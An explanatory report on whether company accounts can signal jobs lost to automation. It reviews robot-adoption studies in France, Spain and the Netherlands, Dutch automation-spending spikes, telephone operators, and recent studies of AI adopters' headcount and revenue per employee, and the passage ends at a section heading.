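A growing company's purchases can rise relative to its payroll even if it hasn't outsourced any existing jobs. Mertens and Schoefer (2024), in *From Labor to Intermediates*, found that German manufacturers shift from labor to purchased inputs as they grow. When a company's output grew by about 10% over four years, labor's share of its costs typically fell by 0.7 points and the share of purchased inputs rose by 1.1 points. Company data from 11 other countries show the same pattern. Most of these inputs are materials,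 energy and components, and temp agency workers make up only about 1% of costs.

Giannoni and Mertens apply a version of this check to whole industries. If companies replace workers with machines or software, they should need less labor from contractors too, so spending on bought-in labor services should fall along with payroll. If they are outsourcing, that spending should rise as payroll falls. US industry data from 1997 to 2016 fit outsourcing better. Applying the test to AI adopters would require separating spending on AI from spending on contractors, which US filings don't do because both are purchased services.

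**Purchase commitments** are amounts a company has agreed to pay suppliers in future years. A new multi-year commitment that appears as headcount falls could point to an outsourcing contract. US accounting rules require companies to disclose only some of their non-cancelable long-term commitments, and the SEC dropped its requirement for a table of contractual obligations in 2020. Companies that still report a total often combine cloud computing, components and services in it. A large cloud commitment isn't clear evidence of AI replacing staff, since the company may be buying computing power for its products.

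Companies also have to file some important contracts in full, as "Exhibit 10" to their reports. In *Routine Work, Firm Boundaries, and the Rise of Local Supplier Entry*, Altindag, Dutta and colleagues (2026) searched these contracts for outsourcing language, such as terms that specify results and deliverables. It had become more common in the industries that matter most to areas with a lot of routine work. Loan agreements did not change in this way, which suggests that the trend wasn't just a change in how lawyers write contracts. The method works for industries over many years, but it would seldom catch one company's $14m support contract, because companies generally don't have to file ordinary business contracts unless they depend heavily on them.

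Suppliers' accounts are the only check that can show whether people are still doing the work. If the invented company's contractor hires 200 people, AI hasn't replaced anyone. If the contractor does the work with 50 people and an AI system, most of the labor substitution has happened there. At the same price, the client's accounts would look the same in both cases.

An outsourcing company's headcount rarely shows whether a single client's work has moved there. Large outsourcing companies have many clients, so 200 agents would hardly affect their total headcount, and companies seldom name their suppliers. Headcounts are more useful for tracking an entire type of work. If many companies cut support staff while listed call-center operators also shrink, the work probably isn't moving to those operators. Teleperformance, one of the largest, is based in France and follows international accounting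 rules, so analysts can already calculate its labor cost share.

Many suppliers publish no accounts. Altindag and colleagues found that areas with more routine work in 2005 had more new business applications over the following 14 years, and that the growth in actual new businesses came mainly from workplaces with one to four employees. They link the pattern to larger companies outsourcing office work that someone still has to do locally. Big contractors also pass work on to smaller ones, as the Upjohn Institute describes in the cleaning industry. An analyst who finds no hiring at listed suppliers may therefore have missed hiring at small firms.

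## What accounts showed in earlier waves of automation

Earlier waves of automation offer a test of these ratios, because economists know roughly when many European factories installed robots and when American telephone exchanges stopped needing operators. If the ratios give early warning, they should have changed at the companies that automated, and done so before jobs disappeared.

### Robots in French factories

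*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers that operated from 2010 to 2015. It used customs records, tax files, robot suppliers' client lists and a government survey to identify 598 that bought industrial robots in those years. These 598 were about 1% of the companies but employed 20% of the workers.

The study compared each adopter's change between 2010 and 2015 with those at companies in the same narrow industry and the same local labor market, allowing for differences in initial size and productivity. The table shows how much more or less each figure changed at adopters. The first column counts every company equally, and the second weights companies by the hours their staff worked.

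| Adopters compared with similar companies, 2010–2015 | Equal weights | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +14% | +12% |
| Value added | +20% | +9% |
| Employees | +8% | +4% |
| Sales per employee | +6% | +8% |
| Wages as a share of sales | −0.7 points | −1.2 points |
| Labor share | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |

Every ratio moved in the direction the method predicts. Adopters that exported charged no more than comparable exporters, so higher prices weren't the reason.

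But wages as a share of sales, which is close to the labor cost share, moved much less than the labor share. Manufacturers' sales include the value of the materials and parts they buy, so wages are a smaller fraction of sales than of value added. Suppose a factory's value added is 30% of its sales and its labor share is 60%, which makes its labor cost share 18%. If the labor share falls by 4.3 points, the labor cost share falls by only 1.3 points, to 16.7%. If value added also grows faster than sales and reaches 32% of them, the labor cost share ends at 17.8%, barely below the original 18%.

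The changes are also small next to ordinary variation. A 6% gain in sales per employee over five years is about 1.2% a year, while the same ratio grew by 2.2% a year after inflation at the average US public company between 2019 and 2025. The margin of error around the 4.3-point fall in the labor share implies, on a rough calculation, that changes at individual adopters typically differed from the average by about 20 points. The researchers could detect the effect because they had 598 adopters and tens of thousands of other companies to compare them with, but an analyst looking at one factory's accounts would probably have missed it.

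### Adopters hired while their rivals shed jobs

Companies that bought robots went on to employ more people, so their rising sales per employee was not a warning of layoffs there. Robots lowered their costs, and they won enough new business to need more staff. In the terms of Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, the productivity effect outweighed the displacement effect inside these companies.

Some of that business came from competitors. To measure this, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated each company's exposure, the share of its market that belonged to robot adopters. For example, if a company makes half its sales in an industry where adopters have 40% of the market and half in one where they have 10%, its exposure is 25%. They then compared companies in the same main industry whose exposures differed because they sold different mixes of products.

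Hours worked fell by 2.5% when exposure was 10 points higher. Across an industry, these losses were larger than the adopters' gains. In an industry with 5,000 workers, 1,000 of them at adopters, the estimates imply that the adopters' own expansion adds 35 jobs and competition with them removes 195, for a net loss of 160 jobs, or 3.2%.

An adopter's headcount therefore moves in the opposite direction from its industry's. Its rivals' financial ratios don't show the job losses either. Their labor shares didn't change, and their value added fell by about as much as their hours, so their output per hour stayed roughly the same. For a company whose whole market went from no adopters to all adopters, value added fell 10.0% and hours fell 10.5%, with companies weighted equally.

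The size of the net loss is uncertain. Other versions of the calculation give between 1.2% and 4.1%, and none of them includes jobs that cheaper manufactured goods may have created in other industries. Companies that expected to grow may also have been more likely to buy robots, in which case the estimate of how many jobs robots created at those companies would be too high.

The labor share of French manufacturing fell by 0.9 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, although the average company's rose, much as in the United States. The fall came from large companies, and robot adopters explain about four-fifths of it. The adopters were already large, and their labor shares, which had not been unusually low, fell relative to other companies' after they bought robots.

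Of the explanations Harrison tested for the falling labor share, only market power was consistently associated with lower employment in her five-country data. This is consistent with jobs disappearing when some companies take business from others, but a few companies can come to dominate a market without using robots.

### The same pattern in Spain and the Netherlands

*Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) uses a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. The survey asked companies whether they used robots, so the paper can compare the same company before and after it adopted them. Companies that adopt robots tend to be larger and more productive already, so the paper gives more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in sales, growth, productivity and exports.

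Within about four years, adopters' output rose by almost 25% and their employment by about 10%. Their labor cost share fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, far more than in France, though the two figures may not use the same measure. The output and employment estimates imply that output per employee rose by roughly 13% to 19%. Average wages didn't change significantly, so the rise in output per employee accounts for the lower labor cost share.

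Rivals of robot users lost jobs in Spain too. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to one-half, companies without robots cut about 10% of their jobs, and their output fell by about 16%. They were also more likely to close. Revenue per employee would therefore have fallen at the companies that were losing jobs and risen at those that were hiring. An analyst trying to predict job losses would have had to look for falling revenue per employee instead of the usual rise, but that would also have picked up companies that were doing badly for other reasons.

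Dutch data give similar results. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found that between 2009 and 2020 robot adopters' output rose by about 15% and their employment by 4% relative to similar companies, while their labor share fell by about 5 percentage points. The paper used a low threshold for adoption, counting any company that had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, but stricter cut-offs gave very similar results.

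*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that a typical increase in rivals' robot adoption (one standard deviation) cut hours worked at companies without robots by 6.2%.

The Dutch data also follow individual workers. Hourly pay fell by about 5.4% for workers in tasks that robots could take over and rose by 3.4% for others. These differences shrink to 1.0% and 1.5% in comparisons that follow the same people over time, because robot adopters already employed people with higher earning potential. Company accounts can provide only average pay, which would combine the two groups.

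Studies disagree on whether companies that adopt robots add jobs. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which employment at adopters falls once the comparison uses the timing or intensity of adoption. Research on a broader range of industrial equipment at French companies finds job gains, even for unskilled workers, but some of that equipment doesn't automate anything. The evidence is more consistent that adopters' labor shares fall, although some studies find them stable.

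### Dating automation from a cost in the accounts

None of these studies shows whether the ratios moved before jobs did. The French study measures only one change over five years, so it can't separate changes in 2011 from changes in 2014. The Spanish survey recorded robot use only every four years, so a company that reported robots in 1998 but not in 1994 could have installed them at any point in between. Koch and colleagues note that a cautious reading of their output gain is 25% within seven years, not four.

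Bessen and colleagues could date automation better because Dutch companies record a separate expense for it. The expense covers payments to outside specialists for automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems, automated customer service and data-driven decision making. Statistics Netherlands collects the figure in a mandatory yearly survey. The study covered 35,567 companies in all private industries except finance, from 2000 to 2016.

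Most companies spend little on automation services. The average is 0.44% of other costs, the median is 0.16%, and in almost a third of the yearly records the figure is zero. Spending tends to come in bursts, probably because a large project has high fixed costs and is hard to undo. A year counted as a spike if automation costs were at least three times the company's average in all other years. A company that normally spends $4m a year would have a spike if it spent $12m or more. About 29% of the companies had at least one spike, and most of those had only one. For companies with several, the analysis used the largest.

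#### What happened after the spike

*Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that, overall, employment grew about 2 percentage points faster per year at companies with a spike in automation spending than at companies without one. But their employment growth slowed markedly around the spike, and employment shrank in some years after it. This happened in services as well as in manufacturing, while daily wages kept rising.

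Comparing automating and non-automating companies over the whole period would have suggested that automation creates jobs, while comparing the same companies before and after the spike suggests that it saves labor. Neither comparison proves cause, because something else may have happened at the same time.

For individual workers, the researchers used a stricter test. They compared people who had been with an employer for at least three years when it automated with similar workers in the same industry whose employers would automate five or more years later. Because both groups worked for companies that eventually automated, differences between companies that automate and those that never do can't explain the result. Leaving out companies with mergers, takeovers or restructurings made little difference.

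| Effect on long-serving workers | Year of the spike | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage income | −1% | −3% |
| Extra days without a job, per year | about 1 (not significant) | about 4.5 |

Over the five years, workers' losses added up to about 10% of one year's earnings. The published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025), puts the total at 9%. Workers lost income mainly by spending time out of work, not by earning less when they had a job. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the loss.

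In the fifth year, 12.5% of the affected workers still with their employer left, compared with 8.8% of the others. Companies evidently let people go gradually rather than in one mass layoff. The researchers suggest that permanent contracts make dismissal costly, and that new systems may take time to work properly after the company pays for them. Recent hires, by contrast, lost no income on average.

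The total effect on employment is small, at about 13 extra days without a job per long-serving worker over five years. For 1,000 such workers, that is about 36 years of lost work, or seven full-time jobs in an average year. The effect may be bigger at companies as large and international as those in the S&P 500. Roesch (2024), in *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals*, also used spikes in Dutch automation costs and found that they led to a separation rate of 24% at multinationals, compared with 11% at domestic companies.

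#### Why an outsider couldn't have used the spike

The Dutch spike in automation spending is the best evidence that an item in company accounts can change before jobs do. Spending jumps within one year, and most of the effect on workers comes over the next four. But an investor could not have used the spike as a warning, for three reasons.

- The researchers identified spikes with hindsight. The rule compares each year with a company's average in all other years, including later ones. In 2008, nobody could have known whether that year's spending would turn out to be three times the average for 2000 to 2016, or the largest spike of the period.
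- The figure comes from confidential survey records. US companies don't publish an equivalent line, and in the new expense footnote the cost would mostly fall under "other".
- The published ratios would have moved little, or in the wrong direction. If the invented company's automation bill rises from $4m to $12m and the company records it in SG&A, its SG&A ratio rises from 25.0% to 25.8% for a year. Revenue per employee and the labor cost share don't change until people start to leave.

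The event study in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* tracks employment and daily wages. It shows that spending on automation comes before the slowdown in employment, but it doesn't show when any of the ratios moved because it doesn't track revenue or value added.

### Telephone operators

Robots mostly replace factory workers. An older example from office work is the telephone operator, who connected calls by hand at a switchboard. In the early 1900s this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that operators once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the largest US company for most of the 20th century.

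Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1880s, but AT&T didn't begin to replace its operators until the late 1910s. Between 1920 and 1940 it converted more than half of the US telephone network. Cities switched at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare young women in cities that had automated with those in cities that hadn't (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2020).

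Most of the operators' jobs disappeared. Young women who reached working age afterwards were still as likely to have a job as those before them, because clerical and service work grew, including in new kinds of jobs. But ten years later, the women who had been operators were more likely than others to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. The change would have shown up in a count of operators but not in the national employment rate.

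These findings come from census records, not AT&T's accounts, so they don't test the ratios directly. But the pace of the change suggests it would have been hard to see in the accounts. If a company replaced half of its staff at a steady rate over 30 years while its revenue stayed the same, its headcount would fall by about 2.3% a year and its revenue per employee would rise by about the same percentage. Revenue per employee at US public companies has grown at close to that rate on average since 2019, so a company could automate its largest occupation without standing out. AT&T's ratio would have been even harder to interpret because its network was growing.

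### Which ratio moved, and when

The table compares the episodes. The robot figures are differences between adopters and similar companies. Output per employee for Spain and output per hour for the Netherlands are calculated from the published results and serve as proxies for revenue per employee.

| Episode | Revenue per employee | Labor cost share | Labor share | SG&A ratio | Employment at adopters | Ratio before, with or after employment? |
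|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, France, 2010–2015 | +6% to +8% | −0.7 to −1.2 points | −2.7 to −4.3 points | not studied | +4% to +8% | never measured: one five-year change |
| Robots, Spain, 1990–2016 | +13% to +19% (output) | −5 to −7 points | not reported | not studied | about +10% | with employment, as far as data every four years can show |
| Robots, Netherlands, 2009–2020 | about +10% (output per hour) | not reported | about −5 points | not studied | +4% | not shown: average effect after adoption |
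| Automation services, Netherlands, 2000–2016 | not in the event study | not in the event study | not in the event study | not in the event study | slower growth, then some decline | spending rose first, but ratios not timed |
| Telephone operators, US, 1920–1940 | not studied | not studied | not studied | not studied | most operator jobs lost | never measured |

No row shows a ratio changing before employment did. In the Spanish data, about half of the change in both employment and the labor cost share had appeared by the first survey that recorded robots, and the rest by the next one, four years later. The labor cost share could have changed a few months, or even two years, before employment without this showing in the figures.

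Whether financial ratios changed before employment did matters less for robots than it might for AI, because employment mostly rose at companies that adopted robots, and the job losses were at other companies. An analyst could have used adopters' accounts to predict job losses across an industry, but the French study measured both over the same five years, so it can't show which came first.

The SG&A column is empty because factories count production workers in cost of sales, so replacing them with robots wouldn't directly affect SG&A. The office software of the 1990s is a better test of the SG&A ratio. Companies that bought it cut staff relative to revenue, but their SG&A didn't clearly fall.

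### Why office software may behave differently

An industrial robot costs around €100,000, judging by French customs rules described by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, in which €460,000 would buy four or five. Large companies can spread that cost over more output, so they bought most of the robots. In France, 12 of the 21 manufacturers with more than 5,000 workers adopted robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 with ten workers or fewer.

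An AI subscription needs much less money up front than robots do, so small companies can buy one too. If most competitors adopt AI at the same time, none gains much of an advantage, and adopters may not grow and hire as robot adopters did. Their headcount could then fall along with the industry's, making their accounts a better guide to total jobs. But more of the substitution would happen at small private companies that don't file accounts.

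It is also harder to tell when a company adopted AI if it buys cheap subscriptions. Dutch companies' automation costs jumped because their projects were large and hard to reverse. A company that pays for AI by usage can start with one team and expand each month, so its bill may never triple in a single year.

Robots spread slowly in the United States, from 35 per 10,000 industrial workers in 1993 to 149 in 2014 and 255 in 2020. A company can give thousands of office workers access to an AI service in weeks, without building anything. Faster adoption would make yearly changes in the ratios larger and easier to tell from normal growth, but it would also leave less time between the first sign in the accounts and the job losses.

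A company that installs software still has to reorganize work around it. AT&T took so long to replace its telephone operators because they were involved in nearly every other part of its business. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation began only after the company had adapted both its operations and the technology, and that it paid off at first only in larger markets. They conclude that even a narrow task can be hard to automate when many others depend on it. Customer support may be easier to separate from the rest of a company than the work of an account manager who deals with sales, billing and product teams.

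Dutch companies spent the most on automation per worker in information and communication, about €1,800 a year, and the most as a share of costs in professional and technical services. Employment growth also slowed after spending spikes outside manufacturing, so the effect isn't limited to factories or robots.

Ordinary computers didn't have that effect. When Bessen and colleagues repeated their test for spikes in spending on computers, they found no loss of income and no increase in departures among long-serving workers. In Spain, Koch and colleagues compared robots with computer-controlled machine tools, computer-assisted design and systems that link machine tools through a central computer. Only robots significantly reduced the labor cost share. Most of the other technologies helped people do their jobs, whereas a robot takes over a task from start to finish. An AI tool that drafts an email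 for a support agent is closer to the computers in these studies, and one that resolves the customer's complaint without an agent is closer to the robots. A company can buy both from one provider under one contract, and its accounts would record a single bill.

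## What the accounts of AI-adopting companies show

Companies don't report AI spending as a separate line in their accounts, so researchers comparing AI adopters with other companies have to identify the adopters in other ways. Recent studies have used managers' statements to investors, the text of 10-Ks, payments to AI providers and estimates from finance chiefs. The results conflict, partly because each method identifies different companies.

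### Companies that describe their AI use to investors

Rice and Guerrini ran a keyword search for sentences about AI in 340,361 transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. They then used an OpenAI language model to classify whether each sentence showed that the company was using, testing or investing in AI at the time. For example, a statement by the freight company XPO that it had deployed AI models to improve its freight flows counted, but a remark that AI is "top of mind for everyone today" didn't. The model's classifications matched those of human readers for 87% of a test sample of 500 sentences.

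A company counted as an adopter once it had described its own AI use in two consecutive quarters. Of 13,331 listed companies worldwide, 2,756 had done so by the end of 2025, and 9,021 had never mentioned any AI use of their own.

Adopters were larger and growing faster to begin with, so Rice and Guerrini paired adopters with companies in the same sector that never adopted AI and had similar revenue, headcount, profit margins, SG&A ratios and recent growth, among other measures, over the previous two years. They found matches for 1,296 adopters and tracked how fast both groups grew over the next three years.

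The matching makes a large difference. In a March 2026 version of the study, Rice and Guerrini found that employment growth at adopters was 0.2 percentage points lower than at all other companies, which is indistinguishable from zero, but 1.1 points lower than at matched companies.

### Did anything change after ChatGPT?

Rice and Guerrini compare separate estimates for the quarters before and since late 2022, and conclude that adopters began replacing labor after ChatGPT's release. Each figure in the table is the gap between adopters' yearly growth and that of their matched companies, in percentage points. The number in brackets is the standard error, which indicates how far chance could have moved the estimate. Researchers usually take an estimate seriously if it is at least twice its standard error. The last column is calculated from the other two.

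| Adopters' growth relative to matched companies | Before late 2022 | Since late 2022 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.34 (0.42) | −0.69 (0.30) | −0.35 (0.52) |
| Revenue | −1.75 (0.70) | +0.73 (0.84) | +2.48 (1.09) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.44 (0.64) | +1.59 (0.87) | +3.03 (1.08) |

Since late 2022, adopters' headcount has grown 0.69 percentage points a year more slowly, a statistically significant difference. At a company with 2,000 employees, that means about 14 fewer people after a year. Revenue per employee has grown 1.59 percentage points a year faster, but this difference is only marginally significant.

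The employment gap between adopters and their matched companies may not have widened, even though it is significant only in the second period. Combining the two periods' standard errors gives a standard error of about √(0.42² + 0.30²) = 0.52 for the shift, which is larger than the shift itself. Adopters may have been hiring slightly less all along. For revenue per employee, the shift is almost three times its standard error, so a real change is much more likely.

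This calculation treats the errors in the two periods as independent, although some of the same companies appear in both. In the worst case, the standard error for revenue per employee would be 1.51, and the shift would still be twice that. The employment shift would become significant only if the errors in the two periods were almost perfectly correlated.

Rice and Guerrini's March version offers somewhat better evidence of a change in hiring. It found employment growth 0.5 points lower at companies that adopted AI before 2023 and 1.7 points lower at those that adopted later. By the same rough calculation, that gap is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

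The rise in revenue per employee also came mostly from revenue rather than staffing, despite the label "labor substitution." Growth in revenue per employee is roughly revenue growth minus employment growth. Of the 3-point shift, about 2.5 points came from revenue and about a third of a point from employment. Adopters' sales had been lagging behind those of matched companies but stopped lagging after 2022.

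AI is one possible reason for that, but the two periods contain different adopters. A company that adopted AI in early 2018 affects only the first column, and one that adopted in 2023 affects only the second. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that interest rates rose after 2022 and many technology companies cut back. Leaving out US technology companies shrinks the employment gap for the whole period from 0.95 to 0.76 points, though the gap remains significant.

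Comparing types of AI use doesn't clearly show substitution either. The March version separated companies that used AI only in their products from those that used it only internally, for example in back-office work. If AI were replacing staff, the internal users should have cut hiring most. Employment growth was 0.9 points lower at the internal users and 1.3 points lower at the product-only users. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the two groups, but they give no sign that internal use reduces employment growth more.

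#### Quarterly growth from a yearly headcount

The study uses quarterly headcount growth rates, but most US companies publish their headcount only once a year. The headcounts come from Capital IQ, a commercial database of company accounts, and Rice and Guerrini don't explain how they obtained figures for the quarters in between.

If the database repeats the last annual figure until the next one appears, changes in employment show up late. For a company that first becomes an adopter in the first quarter of 2024, employment growth in each of the first three quarters of that year would be the change from December 2022 to December 2023, before the company became an adopter. If the database instead draws a straight line between annual figures, layoffs in November would seem to start in the first quarter.

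Neither problem should distort three-year averages much, especially since the matched companies' headcounts have the same flaw. The March version also found that the employment gap grew from about 0.7 points in the first five quarters to 2.1 points in the third year, when old headcounts matter less. But the study can't show whether revenue per employee changes before, after or at the same time as headcount.

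A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that individual pairs typically differed from the average by around 10 points in employment growth and 30 points in revenue per employee. An effect of 1.6 points would therefore be too small to detect in one company's filings.

### Adopters already earned more per employee

*How Organizations Use AI* shows why simply comparing revenue per employee at adopters and other companies today can give a misleading picture of AI's effect. It identifies US public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations, and examines their accounts for earlier years. The typical adopter had revenue of $2.3bn and 2,934 employees in 2024, while the typical non-adopter had $210m and 424.

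Companies with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to adopt AI in the following year, after allowing for headcount, physical capital and industry. Companies with about 2.7 times as much revenue per employee were 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to adopt, which is a sizeable difference because adopters made up only about 3% of the companies in the sample.

Suppose that adopters earned $400,000 per employee before buying AI and other companies earned $300,000, and that both figures then grew by 3%. A comparison made afterwards would show adopters earning one-third more per employee, even though AI had no effect. Some non-adopters may also use AI from another provider, which would make the comparison even less reliable.

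*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* uses the text of 10-Ks from 510 companies between 2016 and 2025. A language model scored each company for each year from 1 (no sign of AI use) to 5 (AI is a core part of the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means that they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Two-thirds of these companies were in technology.

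In a simple comparison, technology companies with a score of 5 had about 32% more revenue per employee than those with a score of 1. When the paper compares each company with its own earlier years and adjusts for changes that affected all companies, the advantage becomes a shortfall of about 7%. Companies that already had high revenue per employee became heavy AI users, and the ratio didn't improve as they used AI more. Slok's chart of seven technology giants and 493 other companies doesn't make these adjustments.

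Outside technology, companies that were exploring or piloting AI had about 4% lower revenue per employee than those with no sign of it, on the same kind of comparison. Companies with higher scores showed no clear difference. Those with a score of 4 had about 6% fewer employees, a marginally significant gap. That gap alone doesn't show labor substitution. If these companies' revenue per employee was no higher, their revenue must have been lower by at least as much, and shrinking companies need fewer people with or without AI.

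Technology companies with a score of 5 had over a third more employees than the same comparison would predict without AI. The paper tentatively attributes this to large companies adopting AI earlier, because they can spread the cost and already have the data.

Some companies' scores look wrong. Best Buy's went from 3 in 2022 to 2, then 1, then back to 3 in 2025, which more likely reflects changes in the wording of its 10-K than the company abandoning AI and starting again. Apple scored 1 in every year, although it presented AI features for its products in 2025. Errors like these make a real effect harder to find, so the paper's failure to find a link between AI and revenue per employee is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. Averaged by industry, however, the scores match other measures well. In 2025, their correlation with the share of businesses that pay for AI, according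 to Ramp's spending data, was 0.87.

### Small companies that spend heavily on AI

Payment records are harder to exaggerate than companies' claims about AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combines Ramp's payment records with headcounts that Revelio Labs estimates from online profiles. The sample covers 21,559 US companies from January 2021 to February 2026. The study defines adopters as companies that spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and 5,633 companies met that definition. It groups adopters by their AI spending per employee in those first three months.

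| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | none, or below the threshold | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median headcount growth in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Effect on headcount over two years | | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |

Companies that adopted AI were already growing faster than those that never did, so Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with companies that had not yet adopted AI but later would. Over the two years after adoption, heavy spenders on AI employed an average of 10.2% more people than this comparison group. Their entry-level headcount was 12% higher and their customer service headcount 6% higher, the opposite of what would be expected if AI were replacing support staff.

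Comparing early with late adopters doesn't remove every difference. About a third of adopters had venture capital funding, compared with a tenth of the companies that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may hire people and buy AI tools in the same few months. Even before adoption, heavy spenders' headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months checked.

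The average heavy spender initially paid AI providers about $34 per employee a month, while the average salary at these companies was about $10,500 a month. Because AI spending was only about 0.3% of pay, it is harder to accept that it alone caused these companies to hire 10% more people. It may be more useful as a sign that a company is growing and technically minded. The gains were significant only in the information sector.

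The study has no revenue data, so it doesn't show how revenue per employee changed. Its headcounts also leave out contractors, and Stevens had found that companies were buying less work from them.

### What finance chiefs estimate

Another approach is to ask executives what AI has changed. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, Richmond Fed, 2026) reports a survey of 734 senior finance executives at US companies, conducted near the end of 2025. The executives estimated how much AI alone had changed their company's revenue, employment and other results that year, and how much it would change them in 2026.

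Subtracting the reported effect on employment from the reported effect on revenue gives the implied effect on revenue per employee. This averaged 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' forecasts implied 1.8% for 2026. The 2025 effect is about a quarter of the recent yearly growth in revenue per employee at US public companies, so it would be hard to notice in a filing.

When asked directly about output per worker, the executives gave higher figures, about 2% for 2025. Baslandze and colleagues think this gap arises because companies notice faster or better work before it brings in revenue. Executives may instead be overestimating a technology they have paid for. Both sets of figures are imprecise because the survey offered ranges such as "1 to 5%" and the researchers used the midpoints.

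Few executives expected AI to cut many jobs. Companies with at least 500 employees expected it to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected an increase of about 0.1%. Across the whole economy, these expectations amount to about 500,000 fewer jobs, or less than 0.4% of employment, with a margin of error of about 240,000. The expected losses were concentrated in finance and high-skill services.

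The survey also asked why companies invested in AI. The implied gains in revenue per employee were larger at companies that placed high importance on developing products or reaching customers, but not clearly larger at those that placed high importance on cutting labor costs. An increase in revenue per employee at an AI adopter may therefore often come from higher sales rather than labor substitution.

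### Why the results differ

The table sets the findings side by side. "Not studied" means that the study had no revenue data.

| Study | Which companies | Compared with | Headcount | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Guerrini, since late 2022 | listed companies worldwide | similar companies that never adopted | growth 0.7 points a year lower | growth 1.6 points a year higher, marginally significant |
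| *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 2016–2025 | very large US companies | the same companies in earlier years, and others in the same year | higher at the deepest adopters, lower at some others | no gain |
| Kharazian and colleagues, light spenders | US companies averaging 193 staff | later adopters | no clear change | not studied |
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | US companies averaging 27 staff | later adopters | 10% higher | not studied |
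| Baslandze and colleagues, forecasts for 2026 | US companies of all sizes | executives' estimates of what would happen without AI | 0.7% lower at large companies, 0.1% higher at small ones | 1.8% higher |

**Company size** explains much of the apparent conflict over jobs. The heavy spenders that hired so many people are very small. The 1,664 of them employed about 44,000 people in total, roughly 5% of the workers at adopters in the Ramp data, so a 10% increase is about 4,500 jobs. The other 95% worked at light spenders, where the estimated change was −0.6%. The margin of error for that estimate, about −3.7% to +2.5%, includes the slower hiring that Rice and Guerrini found, about 1.4% over two years.

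The finance chiefs' forecasts fit this pattern of small companies growing and larger ones trimming. But in Rice and Guerrini's sample, the cuts were clearest at mid-sized companies, where employment growth was 1.9 points lower over the whole period. The largest third had no significant change. Many of these mid-sized companies would count as large in the finance chiefs' survey.

What counts as adoption also differs by source. Earnings calls can cover AI that a company sells as well as AI that it uses, and only the AI it uses can directly replace its own staff. 10-K filings give more weight to AI that matters to the business as a whole. Payment records count a ten-person company with a few chatbot subscriptions as an adopter, but they miss AI bundled with other software.

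The choice of comparison group can matter more than any of this. Kharazian and colleagues found that light spenders had 6.5% higher headcount than companies that never adopted AI, but 0.6% lower headcount than later adopters. The 6.5% gap mostly reflects light spenders' faster growth before adoption. Rice and Guerrini's matching should remove much of that growth advantage, but it can't control for plans that aren't visible in the accounts. For example, a company already preparing to restructure may start talking about AI at the same time. And if adopters take business from rivals, as robot users did in French manufacturing, then AI has affected jobs at the matched companies too, and they aren't a neutral comparison.

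**The period a study covers** matters because AI improved quickly. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* averages over ten years, most of them before ChatGPT, so it could miss a gain that started in 2024. None of the studies uses accounts from after February 2026, and the finance chiefs made their 2026 forecasts before the year began, so this evidence can't show the effect of the more capable AI agents that companies have adopted since.

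The evidence so far is most consistent with slightly slower hiring at listed AI adopters and a small gain in revenue per employee that may have started after 2022. The gain is less certain than the slower hiring. In Rice and Guerrini's two versions, the employment gap for the whole period was nearly the same, at 1.1 and 0.95 points, but the estimate for revenue per employee changed from +0.9 to −0.2 points. Neither revenue estimate was significant.

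### What companies say about AI and layoffs

An analyst who sees headcount fall might check whether the company blamed AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced US job cuts by the reason employers give. The breakdown by reason is accurate only if employers give accurate reasons.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* lists large job cuts from the first quarter of 2026. Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs, Amazon 16,000, Dell 11,000, Block 4,000 and Meta more than 2,000. The paper states that almost all of these companies gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason. But according to CBS News, Amazon's memo to employees about the cuts didn't explicitly mention its use of AI, although its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had earlier said the company would need fewer people in some jobs. Without Amazon, the total falls from roughly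 63,000 jobs to 47,000.

CBS News also reports that Pinterest presented its job cuts as a way to move resources into AI. A count of AI layoffs could reasonably include them, although cutting jobs to free up money for AI isn't in itself replacing workers with AI.

#### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

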